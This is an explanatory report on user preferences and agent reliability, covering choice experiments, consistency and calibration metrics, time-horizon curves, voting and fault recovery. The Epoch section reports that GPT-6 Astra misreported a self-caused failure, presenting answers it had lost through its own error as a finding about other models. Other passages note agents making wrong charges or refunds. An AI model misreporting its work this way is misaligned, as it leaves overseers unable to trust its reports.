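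Trust and expected savings both seem to matter to individuals. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted AI more had higher odds of being willing to pay for an AI service (odds ratio 1.45), as did people who expected it to save them more (1.41). Trust predicted whether people would pay at all, but not how much. These are associations between attitudes, though, and someone can trust AI in general without knowing how often a particular agent fails.

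### Why people stay and what they complain about

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, surveyed 3,566 customers and found that only 27% would be willing to try a chatbot again after a negative experience. That gives the airline a reason to get the first claim right, although a "negative experience" might mean either a slow answer or a wrong one.

Programmers, however, keep using tools they distrust. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, 84% of the nearly 50,000 respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, while the share who trusted the accuracy of the output fell from 43% to 33%. The share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025). Our World in Data points out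 that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey, so respondents are not a random sample.

Programmers who use unreliable tools don't necessarily put speed first. They can run the code, test it and throw it away, so an unreliable tool can still be part of a reliable way of working. A passenger who receives a wrong refusal has no such test. Some programmers may also use the tools because their employers expect it.

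The largest collection of complaints comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In December 2025 it invited users to be interviewed by Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude then sorted their answers into categories. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3% and loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. Elsewhere in the interviews, 37% described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, and about four in five of them had experienced it.

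The same people also wanted efficiency. Half mentioned saving time as a benefit, and when asked what AI had already done towards their hopes, 32% named productivity, the most common answer. The largest group, 18.8%, hoped to do better work by handing over routine tasks, and 11.1% hoped for more free time. These figures can't be compared with the 26.7% to see which matters more, because Anthropic assigned each person only one main hope but counted every concern they raised.

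The two subjects also overlap. Anthropic's category of unreliability includes cases where the effort of checking answers defeats the purpose of using AI, and one American user described a "permanent 'fact-check tax'". Someone who makes this complaint wants an accurate answer partly to save time, like the passenger who picks agent B at 10 minutes.

Anthropic acknowledges that its sample consists of active Claude users, who had already found enough value to keep using it. People who had given up because of errors, or because Claude was too slow or expensive, would mostly be missing. The interviewer also asked about hopes before concerns, which may have encouraged people to dwell on the positive. Even among these users, worry about jobs predicted a person's overall view of AI better than any other concern, including unreliability.

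Some complaints are about neither speed nor errors. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people try two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, on tasks such agents are marketed for. The tasks were simple, and participants generally completed them and were impressed. They still ran into five problems:

- the agents' abilities did not match what people expected;
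- the agents assumed that users trusted them without having earned it;
- they did not adapt to different ways of working together;
- they produced too much communication;
- they could not judge their own abilities well enough to collaborate.

These are mostly failures of fit with human work, and a success rate would have missed them because they arose even when the agent finished the job. But Shome and colleagues did not test whether users would accept a slower agent in return for a better fit.

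### Giving up speed for certainty

In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) made people give up time to get reliability. They first asked 400 people about a recent customer service episode. Most chatbot users had waited less than a minute, but chatbots had solved 34% to 42% of the problems, compared with 79% to 87% for human agents. People rated human agents 3.1 out of 5 and chatbots 2.2.

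The researchers then turned this into an experiment. A live agent made participants queue but always solved the problem. A chatbot started immediately but failed with a known probability, and after a failure the participant had to queue for a person. Suppose each stage takes 20 seconds. The live agent takes 40 seconds, for the queue and the service. The chatbot takes 20 seconds if it succeeds and 60 if it fails, so with a success probability of *p* the average is:

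20 + 40(1 − *p*)

The two options take equally long on average when *p* is 0.5. At 0.75 the chatbot averages 30 seconds, so anyone who only wants to save time should choose it. Each participant made 33 such choices and then waited through three of them in real time. Their payment was fixed, so a bad choice could mean a longer wait for the same money.

In the first experiment, which analysed data from 597 participants, the share who chose the chatbot when it was faster on average was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than it would have been if everyone had minimised their expected time. Most of the shortfall remained when the researchers removed the labels and showed participants two unnamed ways of waiting. People disliked not knowing how long they would wait, and disliked being passed from one stage to another even when the times were certain. In separate tests where a human and a chatbot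 performed identically, about half the participants chose each.

This is good evidence that people will give up some time for a more predictable service. It is weaker evidence that they consistently rank reliability above efficiency, because more people chose the chatbot when the researchers displayed the average time for each option. Some participants had evidently given up more time than they meant to. The stakes were also low, since a chatbot failure delayed people by less than two minutes and never left the problem unsolved.

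Medical choices have higher stakes. Yim, Chung and colleagues, in *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Consultations*, a conference abstract from November 2026, asked 713 adults in Hong Kong to choose between hypothetical consultations. The options differed in accuracy, waiting time, length, follow-up, price and whether a human, an AI or both provided the consultation. Accuracy influenced their choices most. The experiment is unusual in varying accuracy, speed and price together, and its result supports the view that users put reliability above efficiency.

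That result depends on the range of values that researchers offer for each attribute. A choice between 60% and 95% accuracy will outweigh a choice between waiting 10 and 15 minutes, but perhaps not one between waiting 10 minutes and three months. The averages also combine different kinds of people, whom Yim and colleagues divided into pragmatic, performance-oriented and AI-averse groups. The AI-averse group knew the most about AI, so ignorance alone does not explain reluctance to use it.

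### Giving up performance for human involvement

Yim and colleagues also found that respondents valued a consultation with AI alone at $67 to $158 less than one with a human clinician, depending on the case. Respondents preferred a consultation that combined the two to one with AI alone, but they still preferred a human alone.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, compared human involvement directly with the error rate. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems each and asked which system in each pair they would prefer to be judged by. They varied each feature of the systems independently to estimate how much it changed the chance that people chose a system.

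| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, not 30% | 28.5 percentage points |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 points |
| Rejected applicants can ask for a human review | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
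| An independent body audits it for bias | 6.8 points |

Human involvement therefore mattered about as much as cutting the error rate by two-thirds. The result for human review is relevant to recovery because an appeal can correct a wrong decision. Appeals mattered about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If people valued appeals only for correcting errors, appeals should have mattered much more at 30%. Wang and colleagues consider the similar results at both error rates consistent with people valuing the right to appeal partly for its own sake, although they did not tell respondents how often a review would succeed.

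This experiment varied neither speed nor cost, so it cannot show whether job seekers would wait an extra month for a human decision. Having a human decide is also only one part of human integration, because a hiring manager could make every final decision using software that hides half the application.

*Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing fit with a person's own work. In the study, 287 people each played a game with an AI partner, catching moving targets to earn points for their team. One version of the partner went after the best targets and ignored what the player was doing. Others avoided targets the player was already chasing, kept to a different part of the screen or left the valuable targets to the player. Each person played with two versions and then picked one.

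When targets were scarce, teams scored highest with the partner that ignored the player, but players chose that partner in only 20% of its pairings. When targets were plentiful, they chose it in 23%. The most popular partner when targets were scarce, chosen 67% of the time, left the valuable targets to the player. Team scores had little influence on the choice. Players preferred a partner whose score was close to their own and, when targets were scarce, one that did not take targets they were chasing.

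The players gave up points, but the points had no cash value, since everyone received $5 for taking part. They also gave up fewer points than the percentages suggest. A partner that simply avoided the player's current target came close to the top team score when targets were scarce, and players chose it in 65% of its pairings. An airline might similarly find an agent that its clerks prefer and that barely reduces output. Mayer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred rule-based partners to learning ones because the rule-based partners were easier to predict.

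### What people do when waiting or paying

People's behavior in ordinary use provides a check on experiments, and it shows that speed matters more than their judgments of quality suggest. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. Congestion at the companies running the models delayed some answers for reasons unrelated to their content. In 324,029 conversations, slower answers did not detectably gain or lose votes overall. But each time the wait for the first exchange doubled, the chance that a visitor asked a second question fell by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of a little over 20%. In a separate collection of nearly 4.4 million ChatGPT replies, users were also less likely to continue after a delay.

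Votes between two answers can't show the effect of a delay that applies to both, so a survey of preferences would have missed it. The effect is modest, though, and visitors were not choosing between a fast answer and a correct one.

Speed also changes how reliable an answer seems. The French site sometimes showed a stored answer all at once instead of displaying the text as the model wrote it. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when visitors watched it appear gradually and 29% when it appeared at once, and voters more often called the instant version incorrect. Tan and Yin's laboratory experiment, *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), varied the wait before an answer began. People who waited 2 seconds found the answers less thoughtful than people who waited 9 or 20 seconds. An airline could exploit this by adding a pause to make its refund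 agent seem careful. Passengers who liked the slower agent would then be giving up speed without gaining any reliability.

Spending is another test, but "efficiency" covers both time and money, and people often trade one for the other. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examined services that offer the same AI model through several providers. Among the default settings for choosing a provider, 77.1% favoured performance, such as speed, over the lowest price, which is a preference for one kind of efficiency over another. *State of AI* (2026), which analysed use of the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that overall demand responded little to price and that expensive models remained popular. Businesses with critical tasks would pay high prices, while hobbyists moved to cheaper models. This fits the idea that people pay more when failure costs more, but buyers may choose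 an expensive model because it can do harder tasks, rather than because it fails less often on easy ones.

People are not always good at predicting their own choices either. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), 50 people who regularly handled work email each made 15 choices about which of two messages they would rather have AI help with. The effort of writing a message strongly predicted their choices, while its urgency made almost no difference. Passengers' rankings of "speed" and "accuracy" on a form could mispredict their choices in the same way. But behaviour is also a poor guide to what people prefer when they have no alternative.

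### How far each claim holds

The claim that users rank reliability above efficiency has moderate support where errors have serious consequences or waits are unpredictable. Yim and colleagues' respondents put accuracy first in medical consultations, and Kagan and colleagues' participants spent actual time to avoid a chatbot that might fail. But how much efficiency people give up depends on the stakes and on how clearly they can see the trade-off, and users leave when answers are slow. The evidence does not support one ranking for all users and tasks.

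People clearly want a way to correct mistakes, but there is little evidence that they value it above efficiency, enough to accept a slower or more expensive service. Kagan and colleagues found that more people chose the chatbot when the queue after a failure was shorter. But a shorter queue also saves time, so people who cared only about speed would respond the same way. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study valued appeals but did not have to pay for them.

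**Users rank human integration above efficiency.** Patients in the Hong Kong experiment would pay for a human clinician, and players gave up points for a considerate partner. In Gartner's survey, 87% of customers called access to a human essential when companies use generative AI in customer service, but the question didn't mention a price. The evidence that users want a person involved is stronger than the evidence that they want systems to fit the work people already do. No one has tested whether refund clerks would accept closing fewer claims a day to have an agent whose cases they can take over.

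### A study that could settle the question

The choice experiments each leave out part of the comparison.

| Experiment | Errors | Recovery | Human role | Speed | Price | Real cost to participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kagan and colleagues | Yes | Wait after a failure | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, waiting time |
| Yim and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Right of appeal | Yes | No | No | No |
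| Mayer and colleagues | No | No | How the AI shared the work | No | No | No |

A better study would be a field experiment with passengers with real claims. It would vary the agent's error rate, response time, price and speed of correction independently, and let passengers choose again after several weeks, once they had seen the agent make mistakes. Lee and Yang (2026) have registered an experiment, *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, that varies an assistant's provider, capabilities and price, but a test of reliability would also need to vary errors and recovery.

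To test recovery separately, the airline could offer two agents that both get 5% of claims wrong. The first answers in 2 minutes, but a mistake takes an hour of the passenger's time to correct, so a claim takes 5 minutes on average. The second answers in 5 minutes and a mistake takes 10 minutes to correct, so a claim takes 5.5 minutes on average. A passenger who understands these figures and chooses the second agent is giving up an average of half a minute per claim for better recovery. The researchers should show the averages to half of the passengers, to tell whether those who choose the second agent prefer better recovery or have miscalculated which agent is faster overall.

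They could measure how strong the preference is with a method from *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026). Participants received some money and bid for the chance to use an AI tool that would earn them $0.50 if they completed a task. The computer then drew a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that much used the tool and paid the random price instead of their bid. Participants did best to bid exactly what the chance was worth to them, since they could miss a good deal by bidding less or overpay by bidding more. Passengers could bid in the same way to switch from the faster agent to the more accurate one.

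Refund clerks would need their own experiment. They could spend some weeks working with an agent that helps them close 100 claims a day but keeps poor records, and other weeks with one that helps them close 80 and leaves cases they can easily take over. They would then choose which agent to keep. If the airline paid them partly by the number of claims closed, minus those closed wrongly, choosing the second agent would lower their pay.

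## Does greater capability bring reliability?

If users want reliability, developers may not have to do anything special to provide it. They already compete to build more capable models, and better models make fewer mistakes. Since no current agent is close to perfect, it matters how much reliability each improvement in capability brings.

Suppose the airline replaces the model behind its refund agent, and the agent's success rate rises from 90% to 95% of claims. The agent now makes half as many mistakes. The airline still doesn't know whether two passengers with identical claims will get the same answer, whether the agent can handle a booking system timeout, whether it can identify the claims it is likely to get wrong, or how bad its worst mistakes are.

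### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues measure these four dimensions separately, calling them consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They took the dimensions from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and propose 12 metrics for them. The table gives one metric per dimension.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation | What a high score means for the refund agent |
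|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome consistency | The average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on repeated attempts at one task | The same claim gets the same result every time |
| Robustness | Fault robustness | The success rate with faults injected, divided by the normal success rate (1 at most) | Claims still go through when the booking system times out |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the agent's stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure | The agent is confident about the claims it gets right and doubtful about the others |
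| Safety | Aggregate safety | 1 minus the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule, multiplied by the average severity of those violations | The agent rarely pays the wrong person |

Outcome consistency is the least familiar of these. If the agent gets a claim right on half its attempts, *p* is 0.5 and the score is 0, the lowest possible. If it is right four times in five, *p* is 0.8 and the score is only 0.6² = 0.36. If it is always right, *p* is 1 and the score is 1.

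That harsh score makes sense when every attempt counts. If *p* is 0.8, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, but the chance of five successes is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The higher figure applies to a programmer who asks an agent for five versions of a function and keeps one that passes the tests. The airline has no such test for a refund decision, so if five passengers send in the same claim, the agent has only a one-in-three chance of treating them all correctly.

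### What tests of 15 models found

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which has to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and changes to bookings. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

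Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 0.2. They asked each agent afterwards how confident it was, and used a language model to check the records for broken rules.

Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more structured customer service tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

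Consistency improved little. Even with the setting that controls randomness in a model's output at zero, agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Reasoning models do not offer that setting, so they ran on their defaults. Across attempts, agents chose similar kinds of action but took them in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied widely. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt the same task.

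Most agents handled failed tools and changed data formats well, but many had more trouble with reworded instructions, which is surprising for language models. For example, an agent might recover when a booking system fails but respond differently to "I want my money back" and "please refund my ticket".

Newer models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, so the airline would have to monitor the charges and refunds it bought the agent to handle.

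Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate, also improved noticeably. But a calibrated agent may still be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones. If the refund agent gets 90% of claims right and reports 90% confidence on every claim, it is perfectly calibrated, but the airline can't use those reports to decide which claims to send to a clerk. Rabanser and colleagues also measure discrimination, the ability to separate successes from failures. It generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

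The final version of the paper, published at the machine learning conference ICML, corrects a mistake in how the preprint calculated outcome consistency, so the preprint's figures for that measure should not be used. Princeton HAL, a university dashboard of agent evaluations, lists scores for GPT-5.5, one of the newest models in the study. On one benchmark, GPT-5.5 got 62.8% of tasks right and scored 0.95 for robustness but only 0.61 for consistency. On another, it got 79.5% right and scored 0.97 for robustness and 0.84 for consistency. The 15 models in the study do not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out later in 2026.

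### How much the scores can show

An agent that wrongly rejects every valid claim has a *p* of 0, and (2 × 0 − 1)² is 1, so its outcome consistency is perfect. If it also reports zero confidence in its answers, its Brier score is perfect too. This can happen because reliability is measured separately from capability, so readers need the success rate to interpret a reliability score.

The Brier score has the opposite problem, because it rewards accuracy even when the agent can't tell which tasks it got wrong. An agent that gets 79.5% of tasks right and reports 79.5% confidence every time would score 1 − 0.795 × 0.205, or about 0.84. GPT-5.5, with the same accuracy, also has a predictability score of 0.84. On the other benchmark it scores 0.80, slightly better than the 0.77 it could get by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence on every task. A rising predictability score may therefore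 reflect little more than rising accuracy.

Five attempts per task are also few. An agent whose result on every task was a coin toss should score 0 for outcome consistency, but with five attempts it would average 0.2, because five results can't split evenly between success and failure, and sometimes four or five are the same by chance. With 26 tasks on τ-bench, moving one task from always failing to always succeeding raises accuracy by almost four percentage points.

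The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Most agents already score close to 1 on two of the three robustness metrics, so those metrics can add little to the total, which may explain some of the slow progress. Safety is scored separately, but also as an average, with a minor violation weighted 0.25 and a severe one weighted 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a severe violation in 1%, although an airline would much prefer the first agent.

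Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work and that they ran each with only one harness. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, say that evidence of reliability may also no longer be valid after a change to an agent's model, instructions or tools. They would count some results differently too, treating a right answer reached by unsound reasoning as a failure. They consider an agent reliable when it notices a gap in its reasoning and asks for human review.

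These weaknesses make the size of the gap between accuracy and reliability uncertain. The gap still exists, because the low consistency on GAIA comes from a simple count of how often agents repeated their successes.

### How small errors add up

Those who put capability first can fairly reply that small gains in accuracy matter a great deal on long tasks. If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *s*, and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is *s*ⁿ. An agent would complete a 100-step task 37% of the time when *s* is 0.99 and 90% of the time when *s* is 0.999. A benchmark that tested single steps would show an improvement of only 0.9 percentage points.

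The longer the task, the lower an agent's error rate must be. For a 90% chance of success, an agent can make an error in about 1 of every 1,000 steps on a 100-step task, but only 1 of every 10,000 on a 1,000-step task. If developers give agents longer tasks as soon as the models improve, the agents may fail as often as before.

Real tasks rarely fit this formula exactly. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better than *s*ⁿ. Steps also differ in difficulty, and one error can make the next more likely. A direct check is to measure how often agents succeed on tasks of different lengths.

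### Success rates on longer tasks

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. This is called a constant hazard rate, and it makes success decline like a radioactive substance. If *T* is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, its success rate on a task of length *t* is:

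0.5^(*t*/*T*)

Setting this equal to 0.8 gives *t*/*T* = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32. So an agent that completes half of all 12-hour tasks should complete 80% of tasks that take a little under four hours.

Ord's data came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve to each agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the 50% length for Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. The figures in the post imply that the model's 80% length is a little over one hour, about a tenth of the 50% length instead of a third.

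Ord has since given up the constant hazard rate. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton which found that the chance of failing per minute falls as a task continues. The new formula raises *t*/*T* to a power *k*:

0.5^((*t*/*T*)ᵏ)

If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant. Hamilton's estimates of *k* for AI models cluster around 0.6, which lowers the 80% length to about 15% of the 50% length. For an agent with a 50% length of 12 hours, the estimates compare as follows.

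| Curve | Length completed 80% of the time | Length completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 hours 52 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Falling hazard, *k* = 0.6 | 1 hour 49 minutes | 37 seconds |
| METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 | A little over 1 hour | Not reported |

The 37-second figure is only a rough estimate. Ord points out that the falling-hazard curve and METR's own type of curve fit the data about equally well but give estimates of the 99% length that differ by a factor of 20. Measuring the 99% length directly would require many more very short tasks.

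Even the 80% length is uncertain. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, which makes METR's curve shallower. When METR treated every attempt at a task of under 15 minutes as a success, the estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 changed to 9 hours for the 50% length and just over 2 hours for the 80% length. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% lengths of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% lengths by up to 100%. The ratio between the two lengths could therefore be anything from a tenth to more than a quarter, and the upper end is not far from Ord's original third.

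Results from newer models are unlikely to settle this soon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks can no longer test the best models properly.

The hazard may appear to fall partly because the tasks differ. If an agent cannot do some tasks at all and does others easily, most failures will come early, and the long tasks it completes will mostly be ones that suit it. METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks near the length at which it succeeds half the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its results on most of these tasks were therefore consistent, which is useful to a buyer who can find out which ones it can do.

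The shape of the curve strongly affects how soon better models will be reliable enough to work alone. Suppose the airline wants an agent to complete one-hour tasks 99% of the time. With a constant hazard, the agent's 50% length has to reach about 69 hours, which is two and a half doublings from 12 hours. If *k* is 0.6, it has to reach about 1,160 hours, which is more than six and a half doublings. Ord reports that *k* has changed little as models have improved, while the failure rate has fallen at every length. Greater capability has therefore made agents more reliable on any given task, but the tasks they can almost always complete are still much shorter than the ones they can often complete.

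### Buying reliability with votes

Developers can sometimes close that gap without a better model. In the million-step Towers of Hanoi experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, a small model answered each step repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead. Some algebra shows why such a short lead can be enough. Suppose each vote is right with probability *s*, independently of the others, and all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins a contest that needs a lead of *k* votes with probability:

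1 / (1 + ((1 − *s*)/*s*)ᵏ)

If *s* is 0.99, then (1 − *s*)/*s* is 1/99, so each extra vote in the required lead divides the error rate by about 99. The computation needed rises much more slowly than the error rate falls.

| Required lead | Average votes per step | Error rate per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single answer) | 1 | 1 in 100 | 37% | Practically zero |
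| 2 | 2.04 | 1 in 9,802 | 99% | Practically zero |
| 3 | 3.06 | 1 in 970,300 | 99.99% | 34% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 1 in 96 million | Over 99.99% | 99% |

On a task of 100 steps, requiring a lead of two votes improves reliability more than switching to a model that makes a tenth as many errors, which would succeed 90% of the time. If the better model costs more than twice as much, the airline should use voting instead.

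Voting makes things worse on any step that the model usually gets wrong. If *s* is 0.4 and the wrong votes agree, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a right answer from 40% to 23%. The chance of completing a task that includes such a step is then at most 23%. Agents also often share errors. Pan, Hong and Xie cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

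The method therefore needs a task that divides into small steps, each with one right answer that the model finds more often than not. Each voter must be able to work from a short description of the current state, and voting must finish before the agent does anything irreversible. The puzzle meets all these conditions. Its moves must be made in order, but a fresh call to the model can work out the next one without knowing how the earlier calls reasoned.

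Much valuable work requires knowing what has already been tried. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows the earlier attempts. Every voter would need that history, and the voters might still split among several sensible next steps, with no majority for any. The refund agent could use voting to decide which fare rule applies and how much the airline owes, but voting would help much less in answering a passenger whose complaint fits none of the rules.

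### Results on real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on open-ended work of this kind by giving them tasks from its own staff's jobs. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the standards it applies to employees.

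Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with work that met an average of 65% of the requirements. But Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In the cost model for the airline's agents, *p* would be 0 for these tasks unless a person repaired the result.

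One of the failures concerned predictability. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. A reader who trusted the summary would have believed something false and could not have detected the mistake from the summary alone.

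In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a round with newer models. Again, none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models in an index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks. The index compares models with each other, so a top rank does not show that a model's work is good enough to use.

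Epoch's tests measure the quality of the work more than its consistency, since a model that fails in the same way every time is still consistent. They also come from a single employer. And Epoch removes tasks that models learn to do. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Because the tests lose their easiest tasks this way, they will keep showing failure for longer than tests of the work as a whole would.

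The Remote Labor Index gives a clearer record of progress. It measures how often human evaluators judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a paid professional's (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The best result rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*). More capable models brought this rapid progress towards work that a client would accept. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the index, although it got 62.8% and 79.5% of tasks right on the two benchmarks in the Princeton dashboard. The freelance projects are much harder than those benchmarks, but they are closer to the work that many buyers have.

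### What a better model guarantees

Outcome consistency is only partly independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. For a given average success rate, the score is lowest when the agent has the same chance of success on every task. An agent that gets 80% of tasks right therefore scores at least 0.36, one that gets 90% right at least 0.64, and one that gets 99% right at least 0.96. Greater capability does eventually bring consistency, because an agent that rarely fails has little room to be inconsistent.

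Well below that level, the score can vary widely at the same accuracy. An agent that gets 80% of claims right would score 1, not 0.36, if it always failed on the same fifth of them. The airline could then send those claims to a clerk, but only if it knew which ones they were. Greater accuracy does not reliably make it possible to identify them, as the discrimination results on GAIA show. It also does not limit the damage from a single mistake, which depends on what the agent has permission to do.

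Improvement also changes how people use an agent. Suppose the airline's old agent handled 10,000 claims a month and got 10% wrong, making 1,000 mistakes. The new one gets 5% wrong, so the airline gives it 30,000 claims, including harder ones that clerks used to decide. If the error rate stays at 5%, the better agent makes 1,500 mistakes a month, and the airline has fewer clerks to correct them.

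## Is it better to prevent faults or to recover from them?

An airline whose agent makes 1,500 mistakes a month can try to make fewer, or it can get better at finding and reversing them. Engineers compare these options with a formula for availability, the share of time in which a system delivers correct service:

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

Mean time to failure (MTTF) is how long the system runs on average before it fails, and mean time to repair (MTTR) is how long a repair takes on average. If the refund agent fails after every 100 hours of running and each repair takes 10 hours, its availability is 100/110, or 90.9%.

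| Version of the agent | Time to failure | Time to repair | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 100 hours | 10 hours | 90.9% |
| Repairs ten times faster | 100 hours | 1 hour | 99.0% |
| Failures ten times rarer | 1,000 hours | 10 hours | 99.0% |

The two improvements increase availability by the same amount because availability depends only on the ratio of repair time to running time. An airline that cared only about availability would buy the cheaper one.

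### The argument for fast repair

In *Recovery Oriented Computing* (2002), Patterson, Brown and colleagues argued that computer scientists had worked too hard on speed and too little on repair. Computers had become about 10,000 times faster in 20 years but still crashed often. The researchers proposed treating faults and operators' mistakes as "facts to be coped with, not problems to be solved", and hoped that manufacturers would one day compete on how quickly their systems recovered. This comes close to the claim that recovery matters more than efficiency, but it was a research proposal, not a finding about users.

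In *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing*, Fox (2002), one of the project's leaders, gave three reasons for concentrating on repair time. First, operators caused more than half of all outages, so better hardware and software could not prevent most of them. Second, short outages do less damage to a business. In April 2002 eBay was down for 280 minutes, which made the news. One six-minute outage a week would have added up to about the same downtime over a year, but each would have affected far fewer people. Third, restarting a system regularly can prevent failures, because it clears problems such as leaked memory before they build up.

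Fox's other reason is that repair time is easy to measure. Disk manufacturers quoted a mean time to failure of 120 years, which only the largest customers could check, whereas repairs took hours or days. This argument applies well to AI agents. Showing that an agent rarely makes mistakes can take tens of thousands of claims, but the airline can test recovery by deliberately making a wrong payment and timing how long its staff take to reverse it. Sixty successful drills in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that recovery fails less than one time in 20.

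The availability formula has a weakness as a guide to what to build. It treats many short failures and one long failure with the same total downtime as equally bad, which suits a shop better than a medical device. A pacemaker that stopped for six minutes a week could kill its user in the first week, even though its availability would be 99.94%.

Recovery time also includes the time before anyone notices a failure, which is easy to leave out. Suppose the airline takes three weeks to discover that its agent is applying an outdated bereavement rule, then ten minutes to correct it. A status page would show the agent as running throughout, even though it handled bereavement claims under the wrong rule for three weeks. Correcting the rule faster would save at most ten minutes, while a nightly check could cut the delay to a day.

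### The steps of recovery

1. Detect the failure. Brown and Patterson (2001), in *Embracing Failure*, suggest that components should send each other test inputs and check the results. The airline could give its agent an invented bereavement claim every night and compare the answer with the current policy.
2. Isolate it. The airline stops the agent from deciding bereavement claims and holds any payments that have not gone out, while cancellation claims continue as usual.
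3. Restore the earlier state, or compensate for what can't be restored. The airline can reset a claim's status to "undecided", but it needs a new transaction to get back money it has already sent.
4. Report what happened. Passengers need to know that a decision has changed. The agent needs to know too, or it may tell the next caller that the refund is on its way.
5. Learn from it. The airline corrects the rule, adds the case to its tests and, as Pan, Hong and Xie advise after any change, retests whatever the correction affects.

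Recovery software runs only when something has gone wrong, so developers rarely test it, and it often contains bugs. Brown and Patterson recommend triggering faults deliberately in the live system and giving operators regular drills. They also warn that a second failure may happen during the repair, when people are under stress and make more mistakes.

They do not suggest giving up on prevention. Well-tested software and spare hardware reduce how often a system has to recover, and recovery deals with the failures that nobody predicted.

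### Four ways to limit or undo an action

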